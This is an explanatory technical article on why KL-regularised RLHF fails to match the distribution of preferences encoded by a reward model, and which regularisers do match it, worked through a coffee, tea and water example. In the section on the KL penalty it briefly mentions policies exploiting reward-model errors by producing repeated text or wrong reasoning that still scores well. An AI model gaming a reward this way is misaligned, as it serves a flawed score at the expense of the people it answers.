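# Why KL-regularised RLHF misses a target distribution, and which regularisers match it

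## Background: how rewards and penalties shape a language model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of answers. Developers first fit a scoring function, the reward model, to people's comparisons of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

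Even with a perfect reward model and perfect training, the language model that scores best under this objective generally does not give answers in the proportions the reward model encodes. The proportions match exactly if developers replace the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the Shannon entropy of the model's answers, a measure of how spread out they are. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) proved both results in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* has since published the work, according to the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department.

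### Policies and the three steps of RLHF

A user gives the model a prompt x, and the model produces a response y one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The probability of the whole response given the prompt, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The policy π is the collection of these probabilities. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF the action is usually a complete response.

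A policy is a distribution over responses, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different occasions. We can therefore ask what proportion of those responses are of a given kind.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) set out the recipe that most later work takes as standard. The team started with GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next token of existing text.

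1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Hired labellers wrote examples of good responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset had about 13,000 training prompts.
2. *Fitting a reward model.* For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several outputs of the model from better to worse. The team trained a reward model, r(x,y), to predict which of two outputs a labeller would prefer. A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.
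3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model generated responses to about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusted the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses became more probable. This step needed no new human labels.

The result was InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

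RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It is used for style and for preferences that are hard to write down as rules. People often disagree on these matters. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier RLHF projects in which trained annotators disagreed with one another 37% of the time and with the researchers 23%.

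### From comparisons to a distribution

To turn comparisons into scores, the second step needs an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response a positive strength, exp(r(x,y)), and supposes that people choose between two responses in proportion to their strengths:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))]

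Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x,y₁)) gives the equivalent form σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The probability therefore depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If coffee has twice the strength of tea, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69, and people choose coffee two times out of three.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the family of models this formula belongs to. In these models, each response has a hidden reward, a person's choice reflects that reward plus random noise, and each assumption about the noise produces a different formula. Noise from a Gumbel distribution produces the Bradley–Terry formula. The paper also interprets P as the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the population prefers y₁. A probability of 0.51 can then mean that 51 people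 in 100 prefer the first response and that each of them is quite sure.

Fitting the reward model means choosing r to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. For each pair, with y_w the response that the labeller preferred and y_l the other one, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))

Suppose 51% of labellers prefer y₁ to y₂. The average loss is then smallest when σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)) = 0.51, which makes the difference in reward log(51/49), or about 0.04. The reward model therefore represents the near-even split as a small difference in reward.

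Most prompts allow far more than two responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to any number of them. The probability that y is the first choice among all responses is its share of the total strength:

P(y | x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)), where the sum runs over every response y′

This formula is the softmax of the rewards, and the distribution it gives is called the *softmax target*. The full Plackett–Luce model also covers rankings, by using the formula to pick a first choice, removing it, and repeating with the remaining responses. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

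Suppose that a language model is given the prompt "Please suggest a drink", an example from Xiao and colleagues, and that the only possible responses are coffee, tea and water. Of the people asked, 60% would choose coffee, 30% tea and 10% water. Let the reward of each drink be the natural logarithm of its share. The softmax formula then returns the shares, because exp(log 0.6) = 0.6, and likewise for the other two, and the three strengths already add up to 1. Suppose also that, before reinforcement learning, the model tends strongly to suggest tea.

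| Response | Share of people choosing it | Reward | Probability before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.2 |
| Tea | 0.3 | −1.20 | 0.7 |
| Water | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.1 |

Under Plackett–Luce, the chance that someone ranks coffee first, tea second and water third is 0.6 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.45.

It does not matter that the rewards are negative, because adding the same constant c to every reward for one prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. This multiplies every strength by exp(c), which cancels between the top and bottom of both formulas. With c = 2.30, for example, the rewards become 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The constant can differ between prompts, so a reward of 1.79 for a drink cannot be compared with a reward of 3 for a poem. Xiao and colleagues point out that shifting the rewards so that they average about zero helps keep training stable.

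Multiplying the rewards does change the softmax shares. Doubling all three rewards squares the strengths, and the shares become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. The scale of the rewards reflects how divided people are, so any method that aims to reproduce that division has to account for the scale.

### Why reward alone is not enough

The simplest version of the third step would maximise the expected reward, meaning the average reward of responses drawn from the policy:

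E[r(x,y)] = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y)

This is a weighted average in which the policy supplies the weights, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight sits on the largest value. In the 51–49 case, a policy that gives y₁ the probability p has an expected reward of r(x,y₂) + 0.04p. However small the coefficient of p, the maximum is at p = 1. The best policy gives the first response every time, and the preference of 49 people in 100 leaves no trace in what the model produces. (If several responses tie for the highest reward, any mixture of them is equally good.)

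The same thing happens with the drinks. A policy that suggests drinks in the proportions people choose them earns −0.90 on average, and one that always suggests coffee earns −0.51. The reward model encodes the 60–30–10 split exactly, but maximising the average reward loses that information.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states this result as a theorem and calls the outcome *preference collapse*. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term and use it mainly for an extreme case that can occur even with a KL penalty, but the term fits any policy that gives almost no probability to responses that a sizeable minority prefers.

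Expected reward fails in this way because it is linear in the policy's probabilities, so moving one more percentage point from tea to coffee brings the same gain however many points have already moved. A mixed policy can be the unique optimum only if the objective also contains a term that is nonlinear in the probabilities, called a *regulariser*.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and the KL penalty

Three quantities from information theory supply the regularisers that matter here. The first is the Shannon entropy of the policy:

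H(π) = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

Entropy is zero when one response has all the probability and largest when all responses are equally likely. With three drinks and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 3, about 1.10. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, and a policy that always suggests coffee has an entropy of zero.

The second is the cross-entropy from the policy to another distribution. In RLHF that distribution is the *reference model*, π_ref, which stays fixed while the policy trains. Lambert notes that developers mostly use the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In the drinks example, π_ref is the tea-heavy model in the last column of the table.

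H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y|x) log π_ref(y|x)

Cross-entropy is high when the policy often produces responses that are improbable under the reference model.

The third quantity, the KL divergence, compares the two sets of probabilities directly:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, and here it is 0.40 from people's shares to the reference model and 0.37 in the other direction. RLHF puts the policy first, so the policy's own probabilities weight the terms. The penalty is therefore large when the policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference model makes very unlikely, and infinite if the reference model gives them no probability.

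The standard RLHF objective subtracts this divergence, multiplied by a positive weight β, from the expected reward:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model. (Halpern and colleagues write the weight as 1/β, so in their notation a larger β means a weaker penalty.) According to Lambert, the KL penalty was still the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026. It is used mainly to limit how far the policy exploits errors in the reward model, not to control the proportions of different answers. A reward model only approximates human judgement, so a policy that maximises its score too hard can drift into repeated text, sudden changes of language or fluent mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers, all of which may still score well. Staying close to a reference model that already writes sensibly limits this drift.

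Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms splits the divergence into the first two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

For people's shares and the tea-heavy reference model, the KL divergence is the cross-entropy minus the entropy, or 1.30 − 0.90 = 0.40. Subtracting β times the KL divergence therefore adds β times the entropy and subtracts β times the cross-entropy. The entropy term favours a spread of responses, regardless of which ones they are. The cross-entropy term does depend on which ones they are, because it penalises each response by β times −log π_ref(y|x). At β = 1 the penalty is 1.61 for coffee and 0.36 for tea. The difference of 1.25 exceeds coffee's lead of 0.69 in reward, so the best policy under the KL penalty suggests tea more often than coffee, although twice as many people want coffee.

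### Two idealising assumptions

Claims about "the best policy" depend on two assumptions, which Xiao and colleagues call working hypotheses. The first is that, with the right parameters, the language model can represent any distribution over responses to any prompt. The second is that training finds the global maximum of the objective.

Together they remove the neural network from the problem. Instead of adjusting millions or billions of parameters, we can choose the probabilities directly, one prompt at a time, as long as none is negative and they add up to 1. For the drinks, this leaves three numbers to find, and ordinary calculus is enough.

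Neither assumption holds exactly. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing its drink suggestions can alter its other answers, and real training runs stop after a limited number of steps. But the assumptions isolate one possible source of error. Earlier explanations often attributed skewed answers to the reward model, either because a single score cannot express what a varied population wants or because it had overfitted to limited data. In the drinks example, the rewards encode people's choices perfectly, the policy can take any values and the maximisation is exact. If the optimum still differs from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the regulariser must be the cause.

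## What it means to match a target distribution, and when that is wanted

In the drinks example, a model matches the target if, when asked many times for a suggestion, it answers coffee 60% of the time, tea 30% and water 10%. Xiao and colleagues call a policy *preference matching* with respect to a reward model r if it equals the softmax target for every prompt. They call a regulariser preference matching if adding it to the expected reward makes this policy the optimum, whatever the rewards are.

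Dividing the softmax formula for one response by the formula for another cancels the sum and leaves

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = exp(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

So a matching policy produces any two responses in the same ratio as people choose them, according to the reward model. Conversely, a policy that gets this ratio right for every pair of responses is preference matching.

The definition refers to the reward model, not directly to people. *Inclusive Artificial Intelligence* (Arumugam, Dong and Van Roy, 2022) had earlier defined a target from people's choices. It calls a model *maximally inclusive* if the model gives each response the same probability that a randomly drawn person would pick it as their favourite among all possible responses. The two definitions agree if people choose as the Plackett–Luce model assumes and the reward model has learned the right strengths. If people choose differently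 (their majority preferences can even be cyclic), a policy can match the reward model exactly and still misrepresent the population.

### Questions with a correct answer

In practice, Xiao and colleagues require a match only on prompts where no single answer is correct and the response depends on opinion or taste. This restriction is needed because, if 90% of labellers preferred the right answer to an arithmetic question and 10% preferred a wrong one, a matching policy would give the wrong answer one time in ten.

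However, they mention the exemption only in their commentary, and their objective applies the same regulariser to all prompts. Developers would have to separate out the factual prompts or rely on the reward model to learn very large gaps in reward between answers. With two possible answers, the correct one's reward must be higher by log 99, about 4.6, for it to get 99% of the probability. The problem is smaller where developers train on checkable tasks separately, as Lambert describes.

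A correct answer also doesn't determine the method for reaching it. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates. If only coordinates work, a model that always uses the majority method fails on every attempt.

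### Diversity, calibration and the most preferred answer

Matching differs from *diversity*, which means producing many different answers. A policy that suggests each drink a third of the time is more diverse than a matching one, but it suggests water more than three times as often as people choose it. When 99 people in 100 give the same answer, a matching policy gives that answer 99% of the time.

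Some arguments for matching are arguments for diversity. Arumugam and colleagues describe an amateur writer who samples a few dozen articles from a model and keeps the best one, which is pointless if the articles are all alike. The writer needs variety, but the articles don't have to follow the population's proportions. Someone hoping for water has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once in ten suggestions from the matching policy, compared with 98% from the uniform policy.

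*Calibration* usually means that a model's confidence equals its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right. Slocum and colleagues use the word both in this sense and for agreement with a population's preferences. The two senses differ when a misconception is popular. If 70% of people prefer a false answer, a matching policy gives it 70% of the time, while a well-informed calibrated model gives it very little probability. Arumugam and colleagues also want a medical model to spread its diagnoses when a patient's symptoms are unlike anything in its training data. This calls for calibration, because the spread should reflect the model's uncertainty, not how many people favour each diagnosis.

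Matching also differs from *choosing the most preferred answer*, and here the two aims conflict directly. Suppose that one model always suggests coffee, another matches people's shares, and a randomly drawn person judges each pair of suggestions. When both suggest coffee, a coin decides. Under Bradley–Terry, the first model wins with probability

0.6 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 6/7 ≈ 0.59

Arumugam and colleagues prove more generally that for any model, some other model that gives one fixed answer to each prompt wins at least half of their comparisons on average. So a developer who selects models by win rate has no reason to select one that matches the target distribution. The paper instead proposes a score based on the probability that a model gave to the response the judge chose, relative to the other response shown. Under the Plackett–Luce assumption, the maximally inclusive model scores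 at least as well on average as any competitor.

### Do people disagree, or do they make mistakes?

The case for matching starts from the premise that people disagree. Xiao and colleagues support this premise with disagreement rates of 37% and 23%, but they swap what the two rates measure. The 37% is disagreement between annotators and researchers. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in which Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that researchers at Anthropic agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The 23% is disagreement among annotators. Ouyang and colleagues report 77.3% agreement among labellers who had produced none of the training data, and 72.6% among those who had produced it. People who chose at random would agree half the time.

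These rates are substantial, but we can infer little about individual prompts from an average. A rate of 23% would arise if people split 87–13 on every comparison, or if they agreed completely on 54% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest.

A disagreement rate also doesn't show whether people hold different opinions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) reports significant disagreement even among labellers who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent, because many of the pairs were too similar to have a clear winner.

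If the disagreement comes from error, the policy should not reproduce it. Suppose that everyone would prefer y₁ on reflection but picks y₂ by accident 20% of the time. A matching policy then also produces y₂ 20% of the time. Doubling the rewards cuts this to about 6%. Slocum and colleagues likewise argue that when labels are noisy, giving the majority extra weight works like taking a vote and can improve the policy. They attribute much of the 37% to random noise.

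It is hard to tell from agreement rates how much of the disagreement is noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Replacing one label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Errors cancelling out could explain that gain, but so could sincere differences of opinion. If opinion were split 83–17, two people would agree about 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a fourth person about 78% of the time. Asking the same people the same questions again would be more informative, since a sincere minority should mostly repeat its answers.

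Whether a model should reproduce a split among annotators also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' judgement and annotators who provide evidence, and places Bai and colleagues' project in the evidence group. If annotators stand in for the designers, departing from the designers' judgement is an error. If they provide evidence about which response is better, a 60/40 split is a reason for uncertainty, but there is no obvious reason to give the minority's answer 40% of the time. Matching makes most sense if the annotators speak for a population whose opinions count in their own right.

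In that case, who the crowdworkers are matters a great deal. In the Anthropic project, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. A policy that matched a reward model fitted to their choices would mostly reproduce the proportions of preferences among those 20 people.

### When the proportions matter

The next premise is that decisions depend on the proportions. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, whose decision might depend on whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. This example doesn't quite need matching, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would also distinguish the two cases. A better example compares 90–10 with 55–45, where the majority is the same but the chain can safely leave out the less popular dish only at 90–10.

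Arumugam and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. A decision-maker samples responses from a model, treats them as survey answers, and takes the action with the highest average value across them, where values range from 0 to 1. With a maximally inclusive model, 1,000 samples and two possible actions, the chosen action's value is within 0.1 of the best one's with at least 95% probability. The guarantee weakens as the KL divergence from the population's distribution to the model's grows, and there is no guarantee if the model never produces a response that some people would choose. They also construct a case in which a model does at least as well as the maximally inclusive one in head-to-head comparisons, but leads to a decision that is worse by at least a third of the scale, however many samples are taken.

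This is a good argument for matching if someone uses the model as a survey. It covers ordinary use only if we also assume that a model which answers for many people should show the range of their opinions. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, people split 55–20–15–10 between four policies when asked for the best way to reduce income inequality. A model that gave the most popular answer 99% of the time would present one view to almost everyone who asked.

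I think the premise is plausible, but it does not lead straight to matching.

Someone who asks once sees only one answer, and if they get the answer that 10% of people prefer, they can't tell that the other 90% prefer something else. A response that stated the four percentages would tell them more. Arumugam and colleagues reply that a full list of responses and probabilities would be far too long to use. That is true for articles, but a question with four options needs only four percentages. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate opinion distributions explicitly by having a model generate several perspectives within each demographic group. Their method needed no task-specific fine-tuning, and its estimates were 8.4% to 26.4% closer to the target than an earlier method's, measured by Jensen–Shannon distance.

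Matching also gives fewer users their favourite drink than always suggesting coffee does. If each person receives one suggestion from the matching policy, 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, get their favourite, compared with 60% if everyone is offered coffee. Anyone who thinks a model should maximise expected satisfaction will therefore prefer the policy that always suggests coffee. As with expected reward, there is always a single response that maximises expected satisfaction.

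However, comparisons don't measure satisfaction. Halpern and colleagues show that populations with identical comparison data can differ in which response gives more satisfaction on average. Suppose everyone's personal reward for coffee is 0.41 higher than for tea. Coffee then wins 60% of comparisons and gives more satisfaction. Now suppose instead that 65% of people favour coffee by 2.5 and the other 35% favour tea by 10. Coffee still wins 60% of comparisons, but tea gives more satisfaction, by about 1.9 per person. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with just two kinds of people, any method of learning rewards from comparisons can learn rewards arbitrarily far from the population's average, even if the comparison data are perfectly representative.

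So always choosing the majority's answer may not maximise satisfaction either. This weakens the objection but gives no reason to match, since a matching policy also ignores how strongly people feel. For a single user who wants one drink, asking what they like would beat both policies, although Arumugam and colleagues point out that people use these models partly to avoid spelling out their tastes.

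### One sentence for coffee, nine for tea

So far each drink has been a single response. But a language model produces sentences, and most opinions can be put in many ways. Suppose that people prefer coffee to tea by 60 to 40, and that there is one sentence suggesting coffee and nine equally good sentences suggesting tea. The coffee sentence beats each tea sentence 60–40, so it has a strength of 0.6 and each tea sentence has a strength of 0.4. The strengths add up to 0.6 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.2, and the softmax target gives tea

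3.6 / 4.2 ≈ 86%

The reward model here predicts every pairwise comparison correctly, but a preference-matching policy suggests tea, the less popular drink, six times out of seven. With only two tea sentences, it would still suggest tea 57% of the time.

People shown all ten sentences at once would choose differently. The 60% who want coffee would still pick the coffee sentence, and the other 40% would split among the nine tea sentences, at about 4.4% each. The softmax formula goes wrong because it keeps the ratio between two options' probabilities fixed whatever else is available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. R. Duncan Luce made this property the basis of his choice rule in 1959. In the standard objection, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. A commuter who doesn't care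 about colour should still drive half the time, but Luce's rule gives the car and the two buses a third each.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, apply the objection to language models. They study inclusive learning, a method meant to reflect the diversity of people's preferences. In their example, 60% of people like one category of messages, which has ten members, and 40% like another, which has N. The method gets the 3:2 ratio between individual messages right, so the more popular category receives a share of

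(10 × 3) / (10 × 3 + N × 2) = 15 / (15 + N)

This is the intended 60% when N = 10, but it falls to 13% when N = 100 and approaches zero as N grows. Xu and colleagues therefore expect a bias towards long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has many more phrasings than one that takes ten.

Maximising a reward fitted to pairs of responses avoids this problem. Coffee has the higher reward however many tea sentences there are, although the policy then produces nothing for tea drinkers. The problem returns if annotators choose from longer lists. Xu and colleagues trained reward models on answers to one factual question, with GPT-4 simulating annotators who chose GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each list contained three answers from GPT-4 and one from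 GPT-3.5, accuracy fell below 50% because the three similar answers split the vote.

As a partial remedy, Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to near-duplicates when fitting the reward model, so that adding a paraphrase barely changes the rewards. This does not fix the softmax target, because the rewards in the coffee and tea example were already right. Each new paraphrase still gets its own reward and adds its strength to the total for tea.

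Subtracting log 9 from the reward of every tea sentence would restore the 60–40 split, since it divides each strength by nine. To do this in general, a developer would have to know which sentences express the same opinion and how many of them there are. A reference model used as a prior could supply weights for the different phrasings, but it would also bring in its own split between coffee and tea. Preference matching is defined over strings of text, without grouping them by opinion, so a policy can satisfy the definition exactly while getting the proportions of people's opinions badly wrong.

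## Why the KL penalty misses the target, and other divergences do too

With β = 1 and the tea-heavy reference model, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty suggests coffee about 35% of the time, tea 62% and water 3%. The target is 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% water. We can use a formula for the optimum to work out how much of this error comes from the reference model and how much from β.

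### The optimum under the KL penalty

For one prompt x, the objective is a single sum over responses:

Σ π(y|x) [r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − β log π(y|x)]

Since r(x,y) equals β log exp(r(x,y)/β), the first two terms in the brackets combine into one logarithm:

−β Σ π(y|x) [log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the numbers π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) added up to 1. In general they don't, so we divide each of them by their total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). The result is a proper distribution:

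π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on the policy. The divergence KL(π ‖ π*) is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

For the drinks at β = 1, exp(r) is the share of people who choose each drink. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for coffee, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for tea and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for water. Dividing each by their sum, 0.34, gives 35%, 62% and 3%.

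The identity also gives the gap between the matching policy's score and the optimum. The matching policy gets an average reward of −0.90 and a penalty of 0.40, for a total of −1.30. The optimum scores log 0.34, or −1.08. The difference of 0.22 is the KL divergence from people's shares to π*. A training run that started exactly at people's shares could therefore raise its score by moving away from them.

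Researchers knew this formula before Xiao and colleagues applied it to the proportions of people's preferences. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) cite versions of it from 2022 onwards and conclude that training with a KL penalty fits the policy to a particular distribution, whether or not the people training it have thought about which one. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* also reduces this training to fitting a distribution, and adds that the reduction depends on the penalty being in the objective.

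### What the reference model and β each contribute

Z(x) cancels when we compare two responses. As GX-Chen and colleagues write it, the log of their probability ratio is

log [π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x)] = log [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] + (1/β) [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)]

The softmax target has only the difference in rewards on the right-hand side. The KL penalty adds the reference model's log ratio and multiplies the difference in rewards by 1/β.

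At β = 1, only the reference model causes the mismatch with the target. People choose coffee over tea by 2 to 1, but the reference model favours tea by 7 to 2, so the optimal policy's ratio of coffee to tea is 2/1 × 2/7 = 4/7. The reference probabilities act like a prior in Bayes' rule, and exp(r) acts like the likelihood.

A better reference model does not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the reference model already suggested drinks in exactly the proportions people choose them. Reinforcement learning would then move the policy away from the target, because people's preferences would count twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy would suggest drinks in proportion to the squares of the target shares, or about 78% coffee, 20% tea and 2% water.

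When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same in the optimal policy as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If people like two sentences suggesting coffee equally well and the reference model produces one of them 15 times as often, the optimal policy does too. The same applies to tasks with checkable answers, where every correct solution typically gets a reward of 1. *SAGE* (2026), a study of training on such tasks, describes how this suppresses solutions that the reference model rarely produces.

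A uniform reference model gives every response the same probability, which isolates the effect of β. At the optimum, each response's probability is then proportional to its strength raised to the power 1/β. A 51–49 split becomes about 60–40 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the first response becomes about 10¹⁷ times as probable as the second. In their example, two responses have rewards that differ by 0.1. This is a 52.5–47.5 split under Bradley–Terry, but at β = 0.001 the higher-reward response is more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

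With the tea-heavy reference model, both effects are present:

| Policy | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's shares (the target) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reference model | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Optimum at β = 10 | 21% | 70% | 9% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 35% | 62% | 3% |
| Optimum at β = 0.356 | 67% | 33% | 0.2% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | below 0.000001% |

As β falls, the optimum shifts from the answer most likely under the reference model to the one with the highest reward. Coffee and tea are equally likely at β ≈ 0.55. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a toy policy that chose among 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model favoured the lower-reward group. The predicted switch was at β ≈ 0.132. In the simulations, the trained policy favoured the lower-reward group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward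 group at β = 0.10.

Tuning β can correct one ratio, but with more than two responses there are other ratios to get right. At β = 0.356, coffee is exactly twice as likely as tea, as it should be, but water has a probability of 0.2% instead of 10%.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the error. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the reference model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The formula supports both views, for different values of β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is too weak to offset the reward. A uniform reference model would give coffee 99.9%, so the tea-heavy one makes the collapse slightly milder. At β = 1 the whole error comes from the reference model.

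### When the match is exact

The optimum equals the softmax target if π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) is proportional to exp(r(x,y)). Taking logarithms, this means that

log π_ref(y|x) + (1/β − 1) r(x,y)

must have the same value for every response to the prompt.

For one particular set of rewards, the two distortions can cancel. At β = 2, a reference model that suggested coffee 47% of the time, tea 33% and water 19% would produce exactly the target shares. Its percentages are a flatter version of the target, and the reward sharpens them by the right amount. At β = 0.5, the reference model would have to reverse people's order of preference, suggesting water 67% of the time, tea 22% and coffee 11%. To cancel the distortions deliberately, a developer would need to know the target for each prompt and build the reference model from it.

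The KL penalty matches the target for every reward function only if the reference model is uniform and β = 1. When people like all the responses equally, the second term is constant, so log π_ref must be constant too, which means the reference model is uniform. With a uniform reference model, the second term must also be constant when people prefer some responses to others, and this requires 1/β − 1 to be zero. Xiao and colleagues identify the same exception and point out that no real language model satisfies its conditions.

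The exception also conflicts with the usual reason for a KL penalty. Developers want the policy to stay close to the reference model because that model is far from uniform. A uniform reference model would give a string of nonsense the same probability as a well-written answer of the same length. OPT-1.3B, one of the models Xiao and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are nonsense.

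### Preference collapse

At β = 1, the optimum underrepresents whichever of two responses is less likely under the reference model, and the effect grows as the reference probabilities become more lopsided. Suppose the reference model makes a sentence about tea 99 times as likely as one about coffee, while people prefer coffee by 2 to 1. At the optimum, coffee gets 2/(2 + 99), or about 2%, of the pair's probability. It would reach half only if 99% of people preferred it.

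In the limit where the reference model gives one of the two responses zero probability, the optimum also gives it zero probability, however many people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* mainly for this case.

They then checked how lopsided real reference models are. They used OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two open models from Meta, and reward models they had trained on a public dataset of human comparisons. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and divided the reference model's probability for the first by the sum of its probabilities for both. They compared this fraction with the reward model's prediction of the share of people who would prefer the first response. For both language models, the fractions clustered near 0 and 1, while the reward models' predictions were spread much more evenly between them.

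These results describe the rewards and reference probabilities that enter the formula, not a trained policy. But if the rewards differ only moderately and the reference probabilities differ greatly, the optimum at β = 1 must rank most pairs as the reference model does.

Xiao and colleagues say they are unsure of the cause but suggest response length. A response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially with its length. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5, 20 extra tokens make a response about a million times less likely.

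Length is probably not the whole explanation, because small differences in per-token probability also compound between responses of equal length. If two 100-token responses have average per-token probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the first is about 38,000 times as probable as the second. Most pairs of long responses will therefore look extreme on this measure, even if both express the same opinion in different words.

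This limits what we can learn about opinions from the experiment. A model may give each short answer a million times the probability of each long one and still write mostly long answers, because there are so many more of them. Similarly, it may express two opinions equally often even though any two sentences expressing them have very different probabilities. To find out whether the reference model underrepresents a minority's view, we would have to group the responses by opinion and add up the probabilities in each group.

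Xiao and colleagues also cite more direct evidence about opinions. Santurkar and colleagues found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant view. The word "collapse" suggests this kind of imbalance, but the finding doesn't show that the KL penalty caused it.

### Positive but negligible probabilities

Many developers add a KL penalty to prevent collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to detect them, and they use a KL penalty and an entropy bonus partly for this purpose. The argument for the penalty is sound, since the factor exp(r/β) is always positive and the optimum therefore gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every string, so no response's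 probability falls to zero.

But a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.1 the optimum suggests tea about once in 290 answers and water about once in 120 million, although 10% of people want water and the reference model suggests it 10% of the time.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) makes this precise in a study of how models lose alternative strategies for solving problems. Let q be the reference model's probability for the option with the highest reward, and let Δ be the gap between that reward and the next highest. The optimum then gives the best option a probability of at least

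q / [q + (1 − q) exp(−Δ/β)]

For coffee, q = 0.2 and Δ = 0.69, so at β = 0.1 the bound is 99.6%, close to the exact 99.7%. Any β below about 0.116 guarantees coffee more than 99%. The bound approaches 1 as β approaches zero, even if q is small.

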